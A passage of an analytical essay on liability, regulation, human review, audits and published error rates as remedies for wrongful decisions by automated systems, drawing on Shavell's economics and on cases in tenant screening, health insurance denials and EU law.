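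Suppose the company's reports sometimes include a stranger's eviction, and each such mistake costs the applicant $1,000. The company can check its records more or less thoroughly:

| Checking | Cost per report | Reports with an error | Expected harm per report | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $0 | 5% | $50 | $50 |
| Clerk compares birth dates | $10 | 2% | $20 | $30 |
| Clerk also calls the courthouse | $40 | 1% | $10 | $50 |

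Comparing birth dates is best for society. Under strict liability, the company bears the total cost, so it chooses that option. Negligence gives the same result if the court requires the comparison, because a company that does it spends $10 and owes nothing, while one that skips it expects to pay $50.

A court needs less information to apply strict liability than negligence, because it only has to establish that the report harmed the applicant. For negligence, it must also determine how much checking the company should have done and how much it did. When software replaces staff, a natural standard would be how well the staff did the job, but hardly any deployers have measured that.

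A negligence rule also lets a careful firm do too much of a harmful activity. After comparing birth dates, the company still causes $20 of harm per report and pays for none of it. If a report is worth $25 to a landlord, the company can sell it at a profit, though it costs society $30. Under strict liability the company would have to charge at least $30, and the landlord wouldn't buy the report. This problem with negligence matters for automation because software makes each extra decision cheap. Michigan's fraud findings, for instance, roughly doubled after it introduced MiDAS.

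When the victims are customers who understand the risk, Shavell notes, they pay less for a risky product, so the firm has the right incentives without liability. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, go further, arguing that for many widely sold products the benefits of liability may not justify its costs, because market forces and regulation already make firms careful. Their argument is much weaker for tenant screening, where the person harmed isn't the buyer.

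### When victims don't sue or the firm can't pay

Suppose only one in 100 wronged applicants sues the screening company. Under strict liability, the company then expects to pay 50 cents per report if it checks nothing and $10.20 if it compares birth dates, so it stops checking.

Shavell proposes raising damages to make up for the chance that a firm never pays. If the chance of paying is *q* and the harm is *h*, damages of *h*/*q* restore the right incentive. With a 1% chance of paying, a $1,000 mistake would call for $100,000 in damages. American courts sometimes award punitive damages, but many laws set far lower limits. The debt collection statute, for example, allows at most $1,000 on top of actual losses and legal fees.

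Many victims don't sue because a lawsuit would cost more than they lost. In one of Shavell's examples, a firm could prevent a certain harm by spending a hundredth of the resulting loss. If the loss is smaller than the cost of a lawsuit, nobody sues and the firm doesn't spend the money. But if victims could credibly threaten to sue, the firm would take the precaution and there would be no lawsuit. Class actions help by combining small claims, provided victims know they were harmed and share a common complaint.

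Some firms can't pay for the harm they do, which Shavell (1986) calls the judgment proof problem. If a small screening company has $2 million and a faulty update harms applicants by $1,000 each, it loses the same $2 million whether it harms 2,000 people or 10,000. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, compare this cap on what a firm pays with the proportional reduction that occurs when some victims don't sue. In the formula, the cap limits *L* and the missing lawsuits lower *c*. Higher damages can make up for a low *c* but not for a firm's lack of assets. At $100,000 per victim, the screening company would run out of money after paying 20 people.

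Shavell lists several responses, including minimum asset requirements, safety regulation and making another party liable if it has some control over the firm. Landlords and insurers usually have more money than the startups that sell them software, and they decide how the software is used, so it makes sense to hold them responsible for its errors. Liability insurance can also help if the insurer can observe how careful the firm is and bases premiums on that. If it can't, insurance weakens the firm's incentive to be careful.

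Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, lists four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether it might avoid being sued, and what each system costs to run. Liability relies on what victims know, so it suits a case like Air Canada's, where the passenger had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Regulation suits harms that nobody finds unless an official looks for them, such as another person's eviction recorded in a tenant's file.

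### American health plans

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, or ERISA, governs nearly all health plans offered by private employers. A patient who sues under ERISA over a refused claim and wins generally receives the benefit the plan owed and sometimes legal fees, but nothing for the harm the refusal caused.

In *Aetna Health v. Davila* (2004), the Supreme Court closed an important way around this limit. Juan Davila said that his plan refused to cover the painkiller his doctor prescribed and that the one he took instead made him seriously ill. He sued for damages under a Texas law that made insurers liable for careless coverage decisions, but the Court ruled unanimously that ERISA displaced his claim.

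The limit on remedies removes most of the deterrent. An insurer that saves $300 by wrongly refusing a claim and later has to pay the $300 breaks even, apart from legal costs. Even if every patient sued and won, the insurer would lose only those costs. If 1% sued, legal costs would have to average $29,700 per case before wrong refusals stopped being profitable.

Lawsuits over denied coverage are also hard to win. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* (2025) notes that patients often have to show that the insurer violated the plan's terms. Many plans also give the insurer discretion to interpret those terms, so courts usually uphold any reasonable decision. The Medicare Act overrides many state-law claims by Medicare Advantage members.

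Employers have a legal duty to act in their plan members' interest and to monitor the companies they hire, but according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), members haven't yet succeeded in suing employers over how they run health plans. The Labor Department has had more success. It accused a large claims administrator of automatically refusing claims in bulk without assessing each one, and the company settled by setting up a fund for members. The case may not have involved AI, but the alleged practice was the same one ProPublica described at Cigna. The department can act for people who don't know that a refusal was wrong, but only if it notices the pattern.

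### Liability in the European Union

The European Parliament and Council's revised *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable and explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product. A company counts as a manufacturer if it sells another firm's software under its own name or builds a product for its own use. The directive covers products that go on sale after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to bring their laws into line.

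The directive also makes claims easier to prove. Once a claimant has shown that a claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. Courts can also presume a defect or its link to the harm in some cases when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A patient who suspected that an algorithm had caused an injury would benefit from all of this, but the directive covers only certain kinds of loss:

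| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
| --- | --- |
| A defective self-driving car injures a pedestrian | Yes |
| Faulty software destroys family photographs | Yes |
| Faulty software destroys a company's records | No |
| A person becomes medically ill after a false accusation | Possibly, if the court finds the software unsafe |
| A landlord wrongly rejects a reliable tenant | No |
| Someone pays a debt they don't owe | No |
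| A hiring tool discriminates | Not by itself |

The directive doesn't cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy, so it leaves out most of the errors that customers can't punish. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves its clients to bear losses that its AI agent causes. The directive won't change that, because the clients' losses are purely financial.

Other laws may still cover these losses. National negligence and contract law continues to apply, and EU data protection law gives people a right to compensation for harm caused by violations. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have made negligence claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October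 2026 for the Commission to bring it back. Arba Kokalari, a center-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act, though parts of that law aren't yet in force.

### A human decision by law

American states have concentrated on who may refuse a claim. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, requires a licensed professional to make any decision that care isn't medically necessary. Software may help, but it has to consider the patient's own medical history and can't rely only on data about groups. By April 2026, nine states had laws on AI in coverage decisions, according to Digital Health Insights, citing KFF. RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* and the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) describe some of the provisions:

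| State | Some of what the law requires |
| --- | --- |
| California | Insurers periodically review the tool and revise it for accuracy |
| Illinois | Only a clinical peer can refuse care as medically unnecessary |
| Arizona | A health care provider reviews each claim before the insurer refuses it |
| Texas | The insurance commissioner can inspect the system at any time |
| Washington | Insurers report each year on refusals that AI assisted |
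| Utah, from January 2027 | Insurers publish approval and denial statistics and disclose AI use |

These laws cover fewer denials than they appear to. ERISA generally exempts self-funded employer plans from state insurance law, and most workers with employer coverage are in such plans. Nearly all the laws also apply only to decisions about medical necessity, which accounted for 5% of the reasons insurers gave for marketplace denials in 2024. If 60% of a state's insured workers were in self-funded plans and the workers' denials had the same mix of reasons as marketplace denials, a law would cover about 2% of their denials. That 2% would include many of the denials of expensive care, so it would account for a larger share of the harm.

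The state laws may not last either. KFF reports that the Trump administration wants Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws while leaving general consumer protection in place, and it isn't clear whether rules on insurance claims would be overridden or kept.

A requirement for human review may also change little at insurers that already have doctors sign refusals. Cigna's chief executive told Congress that AI is "never used for a denial", KFF Health News reported. Doctors signed Cigna's PxDx denials after an average of little more than a second each. Arizona's and Utah's laws try to prevent this by requiring independent review or judgment, but a regulator can't easily tell from a signature whether the doctor exercised independent judgment.

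### Whether reviewers catch the software's mistakes

The evidence on people who check a machine's suggestions is mixed, and much of it comes from medicine. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. These radiologists were trained to read the images and were taking part in a study, so a doctor with hundreds of claims to sign would probably do worse.

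Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania during a period when a technical fault caused the county's software to show some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even though overriding a score sometimes required a supervisor's approval. They had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records, so they knew things that the score didn't reflect. A reviewer who sees only a procedure code and a recommendation has no such information to check the recommendation against.

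Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. He worried that such rules could also make a bad system seem legitimate. Michigan's fraud cases fit this fairly well, since the investigators had to follow the same rule as the software and got nearly half of their cases wrong.

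An insurer could test its reviewers by slipping in claims that independent doctors have already judged valid, each with a recommendation to refuse. If the reviewers refuse 90% of them, the review is close to worthless. Airports test their baggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. None of the state provisions in the table requires such a test, though regulators with the power to inspect these systems could ask for one.

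### The European right to a human decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

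Vendors could try to avoid this rule by arguing that they only supply a score and that somebody else makes the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made this argument after a lender refused a woman a loan and she asked the agency to explain her score. It declined to say how it weighted her data. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the lender usually can't explain the score either. SafeRent made much the same argument as SCHUFA in Massachusetts.

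The ruling makes it easier to hold a vendor responsible, but it doesn't address whether the vendor's score is accurate. A lender can still refuse a good borrower after a brief human review, and the same doubts about reviewers apply.

Article 22 may soon change. In 2025 the European Commission proposed permitting automated decisions under certain conditions, instead of prohibiting them with exceptions. The campaign group EDRi (2026) fears that automated decisions could become the default for jobs and credit, and that human intervention could become a formality. A compromise text from April 2026 keeps the prohibition but clarifies that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it, according to the Council of the EU's *Explanatory note accompanying the Presidency compromise text* (2026). The member states agreed on their negotiating position in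 October and will next negotiate with the Parliament, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

### Appeals that AI writes

Making appeals easier could make a large difference because so few patients appeal. Patients and doctors can now use AI tools, some of them free, to write appeal letters based on medical records, plan documents and clinical guidelines. KFF describes these tools but cites no measurement of their effect on appeal outcomes, and there seems to be no published trial.

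A high success rate reported by a company that sells such a tool would be weak evidence that the tool works, because most Medicare Advantage appeals already succeed at least in part. A fair test would offer the tool to a random half of people with new denials and compare the share of all denials reversed in each group. That comparison would include people who appealed only because they had the tool, as well as any weak appeals it encouraged.

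If AI made appeals ten times as common in the marketplace plans that KFF studied, and patients still won 37% of them, insurers would reverse nearly a million denials a year instead of about 97,000. Those patients would be much better off, but the reversals would still be only about 1% of denials.

How appeals affect insurers' behavior depends on what a lost appeal costs them. If a wrong refusal saves an insurer $300 and an appeal costs it $100 to handle, wrong refusals stay profitable until 75% of wrongly refused patients appeal and win. If the insurer also uses AI, and this cuts the handling cost to $5, the threshold rises to about 98%. AI that helps both patients and insurers with appeals could therefore leave insurers with less reason to get their initial decisions right, even as more patients get their money.

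A penalty for each reversed denial would fix this. If 3% of wrongly refused patients appealed and the handling cost were still $100, the penalty would have to be about $9,600. But an insurer may reverse a correct denial after the doctor sends a missing document, so the penalty should apply only to decisions that were wrong given the information the insurer had or should have requested.

### Publishing error rates

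Customers and regulators could put more pressure on insurers if they knew how often each one made mistakes. Even knowing that software was involved helps patients. When patients sued Cigna over its PxDx software, three of the six plaintiffs lost some of their claims because they couldn't disprove the company's statement that it hadn't used the system on their bills. Cigna said it notifies patients and doctors whenever it uses PxDx, and a patient with such a notice could show that Cigna had used the system.

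Denial rates like those Utah will require are easier to publish than error rates, but they can mislead, as they did for UnitedHealth and Elevance. A firm can also improve a published figure without improving its decisions. A 2003 study by David Dranove and colleagues found that after New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery, hospitals avoided sicker patients and the sickest had worse results. An insurer could similarly lower its denial rate by requiring approval for many routine treatments that it always approves.

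A published error rate would have to come from an independent audit of a random sample. Without such data, it is also hard to tell whether the new rules work. Stateline's *States try to rein in health insurers’ claim denials, with mixed results* found that some earlier state laws on denials had achieved less than promised. One group is now pushing for insurers to report how many claims go to independent review.

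### Testing before use

It is cheapest to find out that a system is worse than people before it replaces them. To tell a 5% error rate from a 2% one fairly reliably, an insurer needs about 600 claims decided by software and 600 decided by clerks. If an independent review costs $300 per claim, the test costs about $360,000. An insurer that handles a million claims a year and saves $5 of labor on each would recover that in less than a month. So cost isn't a good reason to skip the test, though an insurer that profits from wrong refusals may not want the result on file when a patient sues.

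The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring something like this. For high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits, providers must manage risks, control the quality of their data, allow for human oversight and state how accurate the system is, but they don't have to compare it with the people it replaces. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 (Mills 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*), and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI took effect on August 2, 2026, as planned.

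At least 25 US states have adopted guidance that lets insurance regulators ask how an insurer tested and validated its AI. KFF mentions a proposal for the Food and Drug Administration to review coverage algorithms before insurers use them, as it does with some medical software.

### Making vendors pay for errors

A buyer can also write the cost of errors into its contract. Suppose a vendor makes 100,000 decisions a year, each wrong one does $1,000 of harm, and the buyer has experts check a random 1,000. If they find 20 errors, the vendor probably made about 2,000 overall, so the contract charges it $2 million. The audit can find errors even when no victim complains. Each error has a 1 in 100 chance of being sampled, so the vendor pays 100 times the harm for each one found, which is Shavell's multiplier with a known probability.

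Few buyers would ask for this on their own. A landlord won't pay extra to protect the applicants it rejects, and Rite Aid's first face recognition vendor disclaimed all responsibility for misidentifying people. Governments are better placed to insist on it, as Medicare does with its WISeR contractors, though that trial has no published results yet.

The best evidence that audits with penalties work comes from US food aid, where the audits mostly checked the work of state officials. The federal government has states check a random sample of cases for payments that were too high or too low, and fines states whose error rates stay high. The national error rate fell from about 10% in the late 1990s to under 4% in 2013.

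Some of the reported drop in food stamp payment errors wasn't real. In 2015 the Agriculture Department's inspector general reported that states had been hiding errors, and the government published no national rate for the next two years. When publication resumed, the rate was above 6%. Some of the real drop came from measures that harmed claimants. Nader Kabbani and Parke Wilde found in 2003 that states could lower their error rates by making families reapply more often, which drove some families out of the program. States faced penalties for payment errors but not for eligible families who gave up.

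No comparable measurement exists for the other tools. Lawsuits and regulators have stopped or limited some systems, including MiDAS's automatic findings, Robodebt, and SafeRent's scores for voucher holders, but nobody has published error rates for their replacements. Appeals and credit disputes correct individual mistakes, but there is no clear evidence that they make later decisions more accurate. The state laws on AI in coverage decisions and the revised EU directive are too new to have been evaluated, and the AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply yet.

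### What these tools cost

Lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate victims. Shavell cites estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. He adds that people sometimes sue when it does no good, because victims consider only the money they could win, not whether the threat of a lawsuit makes anyone more careful. Where compensation is the only aim, insurance is cheaper.

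Human review takes time and money, so an insurer that must have a doctor carefully review every small bill will often just pay, as Cigna did before PxDx. Patients would avoid wrong refusals, but everyone's premiums would cover the unnecessary tests.

Penalties can also be too high. Suppose a doctor requests a $300 scan that has a 20% chance of being worth $1,000 to the patient and is otherwise useless. Refusing it saves $300 and does $200 of harm on average, so refusal is better for society. An insurer that pays $1,000 for each wrong refusal will refuse the scan, because it expects to pay only $200 in damages. If damages are three times the harm, it expects to pay $600, so it approves the scan and other members pay for it. Tripled damages would be right if only a third of victims sued, but courts and legislators rarely know that fraction.

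Rules aimed at AI can also keep out systems that are better than people, such as Waymo's cars and the hiring test that outperformed managers who overruled it. A rule that a person must always have the final say would lose some of these systems' benefits.

The outcome depends a lot on whether people's errors carry the same liability. Suppose clerks wrongly refuse 8% of claims and software wrongly refuses 5%, each mistake does $1,000 of harm, and the software saves $5 of labor per claim. If the insurer is liable for every mistake, the clerks cost it $80 per claim in damages and the software $50, so it buys the software. If it is liable only for the software's mistakes, it would pay $50 to save $5, so it keeps the clerks, and three more patients in every hundred are wrongly refused. The EU's revised directive creates a milder version of this imbalance. It makes manufacturers strictly liable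 for defective software but doesn't apply to services as such, so a victim of a person's mistake usually has to rely on national law and prove fault.
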